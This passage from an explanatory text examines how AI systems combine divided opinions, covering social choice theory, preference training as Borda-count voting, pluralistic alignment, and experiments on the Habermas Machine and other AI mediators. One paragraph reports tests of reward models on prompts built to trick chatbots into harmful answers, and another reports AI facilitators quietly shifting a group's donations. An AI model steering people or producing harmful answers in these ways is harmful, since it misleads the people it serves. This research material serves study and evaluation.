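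Reweighting also assumes that each group's documents reflect its members' opinions. Suppose most of B's documents come from officials of a residents' association, but 60% of B's members favour the charge. True support is then 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 60% = 68%. The raw figure of 65% is close to this, while the reweighted figure of 50% is 18 points too low. A survey of B's members would reveal the problem, but more statements from the association would not.

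Weights also cannot represent a group absent from the pool. Suppose a third group makes up 20% of the population but wrote none of the documents, and A and B make up 32% and 48%. Support among A and B together is still 50%. Overall support could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, depending on whether nobody or everybody in the third group is in favour. The system should report that range or ask the missing group.

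Some researchers try to fill such gaps by having a language model answer as a member of the missing group. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tested this on 10,000 World Values Survey answers from 12 countries. Each model received a short description of a real respondent and predicted that person's answer. The most accurate model, which was trained on other questions from the survey, was right 57.9% of the time. But its answers had only half the spread (standard deviation) of the real ones, and only 11% for Nigeria. Always choosing the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6% of the time while showing no disagreement. A simulated group can therefore look fairly accurate and still leave out most of the differences of opinion within the real one.

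### Reliability and due weight on factual questions

Population shares are the wrong weights for deciding whether a charge reduced traffic. Suppose a university study estimates a fall of 6% with a standard error of 2 points, and a motoring organisation estimates 14% with a standard error of 4. If their errors are independent and neither is biased, the most precise average weights each estimate by the inverse of its squared standard error. The university's estimate then gets four times the weight of the other, and the combined estimate is 7.6% with a standard error of 1.8. If 60% of residents side with the motoring organisation and 40% with the university, weighting by population gives 10.8% with a standard error of 2.5, which is less precise than the university study alone.

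Giving both sides equal space causes a similar problem, known as false balance. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contribute to warming and the view that it is entirely natural, although climate scientists broadly accepted the first. Reporting has since improved. McAllister and colleagues (2021) judged that 90% of 4,856 newspaper articles published in five countries between 2005 and 2019 represented the science accurately.

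Stating the balance of expert opinion may not keep readers from underestimating a consensus. In experiments by Derek Koehler (2016), people saw how many experts had taken each side of a question, but those who also read a comment from each side perceived less consensus. An AI summary that mentions a scientific consensus and then gives each side one paragraph could have the same effect.

Under Wikipedia's due weight rule, editors should cover viewpoints in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, regardless of their popularity with the public or with editors. A view held by a tiny minority may get no space, except in an article about that view. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of Wikipedia and its AI-written rival, uses similar criteria for neutrality, including proportional coverage of significant viewpoints and no exaggeration of fringe ones.

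The rule depends on someone's judgment of which sources are reliable, and critics object that this brings in the judge's own perspective. Wikipedia relies on published sources, which puts communities with a small press or a mainly oral tradition at a disadvantage. Its editors' choices also affect search systems, since Wikipedia was the most-cited domain in all three that *Answer Bubbles* compared. Replacing human judges with language models does not solve the problem, because most leading models lean the same way. The audit of Grokipedia therefore chose models with different reported leanings.

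The objection is strongest when reliability is judged by reputation, and weaker when someone can compare a source's earlier estimates with later measurements, because the size of the errors doesn't depend on the judge's opinion of the source. The judge still chooses which estimates to check, so a developer should publish that choice along with the weights. Where no such record exists, a system can describe how opinion divides among specialists and explain how it decided who counts as a specialist.

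### Seeking out marginal views

Weighting by reliability can also silence people who have evidence that nobody else has collected. Standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers and sociologists developed from the 1970s, gives a reason to look for these people. It holds that people's social position affects what they can know, and that people with little power can come to see things that the powerful overlook. Patricia Hill Collins (1986) gives the example of Black women who worked as servants in white American households. They observed these families closely without belonging to them, and so could see through much of what the families believed about themselves.

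Sandra Harding concludes that researchers should start from the lives of marginalised people and examine their own background assumptions as critically as the evidence. She calls this "strong objectivity". It is one way to expose the shared assumptions that Longino concedes a community can miss.

Critics of the theory point out that if every perspective is partial, it is unclear what neutral standard could show that marginal perspectives are less distorted than others. Cassandra Pinnick (1994) objected that the theory's defenders had not produced evidence that marginalised people do better research. Members of a group also disagree among themselves, so there may be no single standpoint to consult. Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò (2020) adds that the people whom institutions invite to speak for a marginalised group are often among its most advantaged members. Deferring to these speakers may do little for the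 rest of the group, much as the residents' association misrepresented group B.

Alison Wylie (2003) defends a more modest version, in which a marginal position gives no automatic authority but can be an advantage on particular questions. This version is more plausible, and people can test it case by case. Suppose one of the 100 documents comes from a hospital cleaner who drives to work because no bus arrives before a 5 a.m. shift. That document hardly affects a count of opinions, and giving it extra votes would not show whether the cleaner is right about the bus. But anyone can check the timetable, and if the cleaner is right, an analysis that assumed every driver could switch to the bus needs to change. A system is more likely to find such reports if it searches for them separately, in other languages and in places such as union newsletters and complaints to the council.

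## Combine judgments when values conflict

Even if the timetable shows that the hospital cleaner is right about the bus, people can still disagree about whether less traffic is worth what the charge costs the cleaner. An aggregator that treats these value judgments as measurements will take the average or majority view on each point. The result can be a position that nobody in the pool holds, whether or not there is a moral truth to find.

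### Majorities that contradict themselves

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo agree that their city should adopt a road charge if and only if it will cut traffic and the cut is worth the burden on drivers. Cleo thinks a cut would be worth the burden but doesn't expect one.

| | It will cut traffic | That is worth the burden on drivers | Adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
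| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A summary that reported the majority view on each point would describe residents who expect the charge to work and think it worthwhile, but oppose it.

Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts, where a majority of judges may find that a contract was valid and a majority may find that the defendant's conduct breached it, while only a minority accepts both. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call it the discursive dilemma and prove that it affects far more than majority voting. Their theorem concerns rules that meet three conditions:

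- universal domain: the rule works for any combination of individual judgments, as long as each person's own judgments are rational;
- anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which judgments;
- systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the individual judgments about that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No such rule can guarantee group judgments that are complete (for every proposition, the group accepts it or its negation), consistent, and closed under deduction (the group accepts whatever its judgments imply). The theorem applies whenever two or more people judge two separate propositions and whether both are true.

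The table contains most of the proof. "It will cut traffic", "that is worth the burden" and "don't adopt it" each have two supporters. A rule that ignores who holds each view and treats all propositions alike must therefore accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, the group contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces the group to accept "adopt it", which implies the two premises it did not accept.

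A group can escape only by giving something up.

| Way out | Result here | Condition given up | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion | Adopt | Systematicity | Overrules two of the three people on the decision itself |
| Vote only on the conclusion | Reject | Completeness | The group has no agreed reasons for its decision |
| Let one person decide | That person's view | Anonymity | The others have no say |
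| Require more than two thirds for every judgment | No judgment | Completeness | The group may be unable to act |
| Accept only groups whose views line up | Not available | Universal domain | Fails when people disagree in different ways |

Voting on premises also requires people to agree on which propositions are the premises. Ben might be more confident that the charge is wrong than he is in any argument about it, and so revise a premise instead of the conclusion.

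The two-thirds rule works because fewer than a third of the group rejects each accepted proposition. With three propositions, at least one person must then accept everything the group accepts. That person's judgments are consistent, so the group's are too. The threshold rises with the number of connected propositions, and ten would require more than 90% of the group to agree.

Views "line up" if people can stand in a row so that the supporters of each proposition are all at one end. In an odd-numbered group, the majority then agrees with the middle person on everything. List and Pettit say discussion might bring a group closer to this pattern. They also consider letting the group contradict itself or ignore what its judgments imply, but such judgments could hardly guide action.

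The first premise of the road charge argument is better settled by evidence than by a vote. If good evidence shows that the charge will cut traffic, and all three people accept that evidence, Cleo joins Ana in supporting the charge and it passes by two votes to one. If they accept evidence that it won't cut traffic, all three reject the charge. Evidence could not settle either premise if both were value judgments, such as "the burden is worth it" and "a city may charge people to use public streets". In that case, an aggregator should report how many people hold each combination of views instead of the majority view on each premise.

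### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Majorities can also go in circles when people rank options. Suppose the city is considering a charge, new bus lanes or no change.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Charge | Bus lanes | No change |
| Ben | Bus lanes | No change | Charge |
| Cleo | No change | Charge | Bus lanes |

Two of the three prefer the charge to bus lanes, two prefer bus lanes to no change, and two prefer no change to the charge. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. If a system compares options two at a time and keeps the winner, a cycle makes the result depend on the order of comparison. Here, "no change" wins if the system first compares the charge with bus lanes, and the charge wins if it first compares bus lanes with no change.

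The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the modern version. With three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- it accepts any individual rankings;
- it always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle;
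- if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group;
- nobody is a dictator, whose preferences the group follows whatever the others want;
- the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

The theorem rules out a rule that satisfies every condition for every possible set of rankings, but it does not show that all group decisions are arbitrary. Majority voting meets the conditions when there are only two options. It also works for an odd number of voters if the options lie on a scale and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. With charges of $3, $9 and $15, for instance, the median voter's favourite will beat the others.

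Arrow's framework also leaves out how strongly people feel. Using that information is another way to avoid his impossibility result, but only if preferences are comparable between people. For example, averaging fairness ratings assumes that Ana's 8 out of 10 means the same as Ben's. If it doesn't, the average is less precise than its decimal places suggest.

### Preference training as a vote

Developers of language models combine value judgments on a large scale in preference training. From raters' choices between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to give each answer a score, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. The standard reward model assumes that

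probability that A beats B = 1/(1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

This treats disagreement as noise around a single set of scores. If 60% of choices favour A, the model cannot distinguish a group whose members all waver from one split between 60% who firmly prefer A and 40% who firmly prefer B. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the choices but is missing from the data "hidden context". They prove that training on such data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives.

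Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a reward model's best-fitting scores rank answers in the order of their actual average win rates. When the scores fit as well as possible, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate against the same opponents. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every answer any score.

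Suppose 100 raters compare three answers to the question "Is the charge fair?"

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | Yes | It depends | No |
| 40 | No | It depends | Yes |
| 8 | It depends | No | Yes |

"It depends" wins 48% of its comparisons with "yes" and 60% of those with "no", an average of 54%. "Yes" averages 52% and "no" 44%. "It depends" therefore scores highest, although only 8 raters put it first and a majority prefers "yes" to it. If the language model originally gave the three answers equally often, training with *β* = 0.1, the common setting used earlier, would push the model toward saying "it depends" 60% of the time, "yes" 35% and "no" 4%. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has a smaller example, in which red beats blue by 7 points to 6 although three of five people like blue best.

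Halpern and colleagues explain that a Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over answers that people either love or hate. That can be reasonable if a group needs one answer, though critics think it rewards blandness. But the winning answer may not be the most common opinion.

The rule also rewards dishonesty. If ten of the 52 "yes" supporters falsely claimed to prefer "no" to "it depends", "yes" would win. But if all 52 did so, "no" would win, the answer they like least.

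Comparisons also don't show how much is at stake for each person. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users are too well off to want information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grants makes an answer one point less useful to 80% of users and twenty points more useful to the other 20%. Average usefulness rises by 3.2 points, but 80% of users prefer the answer without the grants. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that training on comparisons ranks answers by average benefit if the differences between raters follow the same pattern for every answer, but that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone. They add that a small group could dominate if extreme preferences were given their full weight.

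Their experiment used a public dataset in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the helpfulness judgments scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness judgments and 25% for one trained on both. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying helpful answers, so training on harmlessness judgments alone was not a solution.

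Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Ranking answers by the low end of the range cut the 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. A developer can also use a wide range as a sign that raters applied different standards, even if nobody recorded which standard each rater used.

### What recent work adds

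*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences contains a rule for collective decisions. Small technical choices can change that rule, even when they look like data cleaning. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the raters' choices on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before training. The reward model then ranks answers by how many of these comparisons they win. In the example, "yes" beats both alternatives by 52 to 48, so this step replaces the compromise with the majority's favourite.

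Another exception to the Borda result arises when only one rater judges each comparison. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues (2025) that training then follows the majority. However, one rater's choice may not be what most raters would have chosen. The same paper cites Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that cycles become almost certain as the number of raters grows, if the raters' preferences have no particular structure. A single score per answer cannot represent a cycle, so the reward model has to break it somewhere.

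Near-duplicate answers can distort the ranking, much as near-duplicates did with retrieved documents. If the raters had compared four wordings of "yes" instead of one, and had no preference among the wordings, "yes" would have overtaken "it depends". Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but a developer still has to define "close". They also report that a reward model that scores every answer with one formula, such as a weighted sum of the answer's features, can rank an answer above one that every rater prefers. Changing the weights to correct that pair would also change the scores of other answers. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) addresses such failures.

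Some researchers propose replacing scores with a "maximal lottery", a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average in direct comparisons. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, it would choose each option a third of the time, which reflects the cycle in their preferences. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that training towards this target gives the best possible worst-case guarantee for raters' average satisfaction, and that standard preference training can do much worse. But a maximal lottery does not protect minorities. In the fairness example, it would choose "yes" every time, because 52 of the 100 raters prefer "yes" to each alternative.

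These results may not fully apply to preference training. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applied Arrow's theorem to it directly, but *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) warns that the two settings differ. Arrow's voters rank every option on a fixed list, whereas raters compare a few pairs from an unlimited number of possible answers. The reward model then has to generalise to new prompts and to people who rated nothing, who may not resemble the raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a model trained on the pooled choices of unrepresentative contractors is not following society's preferences.

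### Range, distribution or stated perspective

Researchers in pluralistic alignment look for ways to preserve disagreement instead of reducing it to one score. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three targets.

An "Overton pluralistic" model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. If asked whether the charge is fair, it would explain why some people say yes and others no. This suits advice, because readers can weigh reasons they might not have thought of. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains even a single small model to do this. But the method needs room for a long answer, and it doesn't help a system that has to act, since a city can't both adopt a charge and not adopt it. It can also create false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest reducing this by stating how much support each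 answer has.

A "distributionally pluralistic" model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. With the 100 raters as the population, it would say "yes" in 52% of conversations, "no" in 40% and "it depends" in 8%. A researcher piloting a survey needs this, and it ensures that minority answers still appear. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a training method that aims for similar proportionality. But someone who asks once sees only one view, and a neighbour may get the opposite answer without either of them knowing that opinion is divided. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a conflict of values should be visible to the people discussing it, and that matching a distribution doesn't ensure this. The model would also repeat common prejudices as often as people hold them.

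A "steerable" model answers from a specified perspective, such as that of someone who gives priority to poorer drivers. This makes the values explicit and lets different users choose different ones. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) observes that developers then no longer need one target for everybody. But a model may reduce a group to a stereotype, and users who always choose their own perspective may never encounter an objection to it. Steering is also hard to verify. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models apply an organisation's own decision policy. In one domain, models that followed the policy to very different degrees made about equally accurate decisions, so a developer has to check the reasons as well as the results.

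Critics object, and Sorensen and colleagues largely concede, that each of these targets depends on an earlier judgment about which views count. Someone has to decide what is "reasonable", which population to match, or which perspectives to allow. For the fairness question, "it depends" would count as a reasonable answer if the threshold were 5% support, but not if it were 10%. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) warns that negotiation among people with unacceptable values may endorse those values, so a fair procedure is not enough.

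*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) takes the objection further, arguing that pluralistic methods still force values into common labels, scores and categories. A resident who thinks streets should not have a price at all may have no way to say so on a form that asks whether $9 is too much. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin was right, no set of weights for combining them is correct.

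The objection is sound, but it doesn't justify returning to a single score, because producing one also involves choosing raters and a voting rule, and those choices decide which views count. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that people often call averaging "democratic" although it smooths over legitimate differences. The pluralistic targets at least make the judgment about which views count easier to see and dispute. Berlin's argument still allows a city to set a charge, but it implies that the city should present the charge as a decision someone has to answer for, not as the result of a calculation.

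For the question about fairness, a sensible default is to present the main positions, the reasons for each, and how much support each has in a named survey, and to argue from a single perspective only if a user asks. The developer should publish the threshold for including a position and list the positions that fell below it.

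## Write a consensus statement with a language model

A group that has to put its name to one text, such as a party platform or the recommendation of a citizens' assembly, needs a consensus statement rather than a list of positions. A consensus statement aims to be acceptable to as many members as possible. The best-known system for writing one is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The main evidence about it comes from *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024). This is an early result, based on data collected between January and August 2023 using Chinchilla, a language model from 2022.

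### How the Habermas Machine works

The members of a group, usually five people, deal only with the system and never talk to one another, much as the parties to a dispute may each meet a human mediator in private. One question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, takes about 15 minutes.

1. Each person spends five minutes writing a private opinion. The average length is 65 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
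3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, given that person's opinion.
4. A voting rule turns the predicted rankings into a winner. The rule prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners. The members rate and rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Everyone writes a private critique of that statement, and the system uses the critiques to write revised statements.
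7. The members rate and rank the revisions, then choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

The second model is a reward model like those in preference training, except that it also reads a person's opinion, so it can score the same statement high for one member and low for another. It predicts each member's ballot in the first election. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the system's builders report that this simulated election did the most to raise endorsement. They also warn that the model may misread people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. Those people can vote in step 5, but only on statements that won on the predicted ballots.

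### What the experiments measured

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to act as mediator. They trained the mediators and offered them a bonus for each statement that the group liked best. The other members compared a statement from the human with one from the machine, without a round of critiques, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show how the machine would compare with professionals. The machine's statements were also longer, at 126 words against 105, and length affected the ratings, but participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length.

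Another 155 people, acting as outside judges, rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. They saw no difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarising. The article's opening summary reports greater perceived fairness for the machine, which fits the judges' rating on the writer's own opinion but not their rating on fair summaries.

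The critiques helped. In three further cohorts totaling 1,692 people, participants chose the revised statement over the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. People might prefer a revision because they have put work into it, so the researchers had 245 others write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which was given the critiques. The groups ranked that version's statements higher.

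The researchers measured agreement within each group by subtracting the share of members on one side of a question from the share on the other. A group split three to two scores 20 points, and one split four to one scores 60. The average rose by about 8 points, roughly the effect of one person changing sides in every fifth discussion. In one cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

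A control group of 372 people read and rated one another's opinions but never saw a group statement, and their agreement did not change. Exposure to other people's views therefore doesn't explain the convergence. In an exploratory analysis, people converged similarly in the rounds where the human mediator's statement had won, so a good group statement may be enough even if a person writes it.

The initial majority grew in more of the discussions (29% to 32%) than the minority did (20% to 26%). To see whether the statements themselves favoured the majority, the researchers used software to place each opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in each statement's position. In the initial statements this weight averaged 0.29, which matched the minority's average share of the group, 29%. If the majority is at 1 and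 the minority at 0, that weight puts a statement at 0.71. After the critiques the average weight rose to 0.36, which would move the statement to 0.64. These weights are approximate, because the software's placement of people's opinions explained only 41% of the variation in their own ratings. They also reflect only a statement's stance, so a statement could sit at 0.64 without giving any of the minority's reasons.

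Finally, a demographically representative sample of 200 people from the United Kingdom met online as a citizens' assembly for three weekly one-hour sessions. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
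| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is weaker for the last three. Views on Brexit did not change. Everyone in the assembly used the machine, so we can't tell how much opinion would have shifted if the participants had spent an hour thinking about the questions without it.

In all these experiments, the researchers measured whether people endorsed a statement, how clear and well argued they found it, and whether they moved closer together on a question. They did not measure whether the statements were accurate. The machine doesn't check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. They suggest using it within a larger process that includes expert testimony, which their own assembly left out. They also did not test whether participants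 understood their opponents better. Many participants said they had learned about other viewpoints, but people can sincerely say this and still misdescribe those viewpoints. In a better test, each person would write the other side's case before and after the discussion, and members of that side would judge the two versions without knowing which came first.

### Why training for approval can favour vague wording

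A system that selects the statement people approve of most may choose a vague one, because everyone can interpret it as supporting their own plan. For example, if five residents discuss traffic, the system may pass over three specific proposals and choose "The city should reduce traffic in a way that is fair to everyone."

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
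|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Charge drivers $9 | The vague sentence | New bus lanes | No change |
| 2 | New bus lanes | The vague sentence | Charge drivers $9 | No change |
| 1 | No change | The vague sentence | New bus lanes | Charge drivers $9 |

The vague sentence beats both the charge and bus lanes by three votes to two, and it beats no change by four to one. It wins under the Habermas Machine's voting rule, although it is nobody's first choice and doesn't specify what the city should do. If a third resident had put the charge first, the charge would have won. Vague wording is therefore most likely to win when no definite proposal has a majority, which is when a group most needs help.

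Whether this happens depends on how people react to empty sentences. If people rank them low, the reward model will learn to do the same. The outside judges did find the machine's statements more informative than the human mediators'. But the builders concede in the Knight essay that selecting for endorsement in much larger groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". For a thousand residents, they suggest writing one statement for each of a hundred tables of ten, combining these into ten statements, and then combining those into one. Residents could inspect the text at every level, but the system would select for approval three times and could lose a little specific content each time.

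A developer can look for vagueness by scoring quality separately from support. *Agora* (2026), a system that teaches people to find consensus, does this with a rubric, and gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of a statement that may have high support but low quality. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) use a more precise method, testing whether readers agree about what a text implies.

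1. Write a set of concrete cases, such as "The council charges every driver $9, with no exemptions."
2. Ask a varied group of readers whether the statement permits each case, and whether it prohibits it. Score a reader 1 for "permits", 0 for "prohibits" and 0.5 for neither or both.
3. Average the readers' scores for each case. If the average is *x*, the disagreement is 4*x*(1 − *x*).
4. Average the disagreement over all the cases.

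If half the readers think the traffic sentence permits the flat charge and half think it prohibits the charge, *x* is 0.5 and the disagreement is at its maximum of 1. If nine in ten think it permits the charge, the disagreement is 0.36.

Dong and colleagues applied this to statements from the Habermas Machine on eight topics, about 70 per topic, with language models standing in for the readers. They looked only at groups that had initially disagreed. People were less likely to "strongly agree" with the vaguer statements and more likely to agree slightly or stay neutral, while the share who disagreed hardly changed. Vagueness seems to have weakened support without reducing opposition. Vaguer proposals also did not attract more support across opposing groups in four sets of public comments from Taiwan and Austria.

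This is limited evidence against the worry about approval training. In a separate test on 20 university speech policies, the simulated readers' scores correlated only moderately (0.48) with those of real people. Michiel Bakker, a co-author of the study, also helped build the Habermas Machine. More importantly, the study compares only statements that the machine had already selected, so it can't show whether the selection favours vague ones. To test that, a developer could take the 16 candidates for each question and compare the winner of the simulated election with a randomly chosen candidate of similar length. If real readers disagree more about what the winners imply, selecting for approval is making the statements vaguer.

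### Critics and replies

Henrik Skaug Sætra's *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that people who deal only with a machine are not deliberating. On this view, disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand one another's values, so a process that bypasses them leaves out the most valuable part. The builders reply that privacy frees people from pressure to say what others want to hear, and that a system can serve very large groups, so it could include people who would never get a seat in a meeting. They accept that trust and empathy may suffer, and that a policy with support on paper may fail if the people carrying it out don't trust one another. Their reply is more convincing when a group needs an agreed text than when neighbours need to get along.

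Sætra also objects that nobody measured respect, trust or empathy between participants, so the machine may produce wording they can agree on without easing the tension between them. The builders point to surveys in which participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt pushed towards a view, but those answers describe how people felt about the process, not about their opponents.

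*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) recommends the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists have used on 19 human assemblies. Participants rate a few dozen considerations and rank the policy options. For each pair of people, one correlation measures how similar their ratings are and another measures how similar their rankings are. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap between the two correlations. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.8 but their rankings at only 0.2, the gap is 0.6 and their index is −0.2. If their rankings correlate at 0.7 instead, their index is 0.8. People can disagree sharply and still score well, as long as they disagree about policies to the same degree that they disagree about reasons. The index would help distinguish shared reasoning from agreement on a wording, though it doesn't show whether anyone could explain an opponent's view.

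Sætra also worries that people may examine a statement less critically because they think a machine is neutral. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups in the assembly moved in the direction the machine's statements leaned, and found no such relationship. But an AI mediator can influence a group in other ways. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three chat for five minutes about how to divide real donations among charities. In the larger of two studies, 675 people each took part in three discussions, one without a facilitator and two with AI facilitators given different instructions.

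Participants tended to prefer having a facilitator, often because it felt inclusive, but facilitation did not make turn-taking more equal. It also did not significantly increase consensus, perhaps because most groups already agreed closely. It did change where the money went, with the Global Fund for Women receiving 5.5 percentage points less under one facilitator and 3.8 points less under the other. The transcripts suggest that the facilitators gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so the shifts need confirming, but Parisi and colleagues would have missed them if they had measured only agreement and satisfaction.

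Other critics question whether consensus is the right goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe (2025) points out that Habermas did not want deliberation steered towards consensus. The same paper reports Palomo Hernández's argument, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, that the system's training target, data and voting rule all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account without sharing every view in it. The Knight essay adds that the voting rule is visible and adjustable. Researchers working on an earlier version tried rules ranging from weighting everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied member. These replies show that a mediator could have other aims, but the published experiments trained the machine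 to produce statements people would endorse and judged it largely on whether they did.

The system's builders point out that a participant might pull the statement in their direction by exaggerating their opinion. The experiments gave people little reason to try this, because nothing depended on the result. The essay leaves open whether people would take part in good faith if real political interests were at stake.

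### Field trials and successors

The later trials changed the task, so none directly repeats the comparison with human mediators. In the trial with the highest stakes, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders looked for common ground between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how participants answered questions and voted on one another's answers, first in three separate national groups and then together. Software picked out answers with support on every side. One measure it used was the level of support in the least favourable group, so an answer with 95% support on one side and 50% on the other scored 50. GPT-4 turned the selected answers into polished statements, human experts reviewed them, and the participants took a final vote.

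The process produced ten statements, five addressed to world leaders and five to people in the region, each with at least 84% support on every side. Konya and colleagues call this a case study, since there was no comparison group. Peacebuilders may also find it easier to agree than other Israelis and Palestinians would. The design has an advantage over the Habermas Machine's, because real votes decide which ideas reach the language model, and the final results show how much support each side gave.

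*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared AI mediators with novice human mediators and with no mediator. The AI reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human novices did and suggested more trade-offs. There was only marginal evidence that it helped people find deals that were better for both sides.

Some later methods try to prevent vagueness by producing several statements instead of one. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) writes each statement for a different group of participants. It instructs the model to express one clear stance in great detail and sets a minimum length. Readers get a set of definite positions, but a group that needs a single text still has to choose among them or negotiate one.

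Other papers try to save people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that human attention is the main limit on systems like the Habermas Machine, because participants must keep reading, writing and coming back. It has AI representatives deliberate for them. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) also replaced participants with language agents, with the same kind of mediator as the Habermas Machine.

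Language-model agents may agree more readily than the people they represent. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) gave each agent the initial answer of a real participant in one of 100 groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. In comparisons that accounted for differences in how people and agents took part, the agent groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups, and their consensus was not a reliable sign of accuracy.

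Flechtner reviewed 1,980 political discussions among groups of five agents. The agents were as respectful as people and justified their views equally well, but they started with about a third of the diversity found in human assemblies, and their shared reasoning improved only slightly. This is weaker evidence about personal representatives, which start from a real person's views. However, Shao's agents also started that way and still agreed too often.

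Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, defend AI that helps people deliberate but want it kept separate from formal decisions. A developer who uses AI representatives can apply this by asking the people represented to vote on the final text and counting only their votes as endorsement.

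## Test whether a summary keeps minority views

A summary can win 90% support in a vote while leaving out everything the other 10% said. Someone who reads only the summary can't notice the omission, so a developer has to compare the summary with what each contributor wrote.

### The DeliberationBank study

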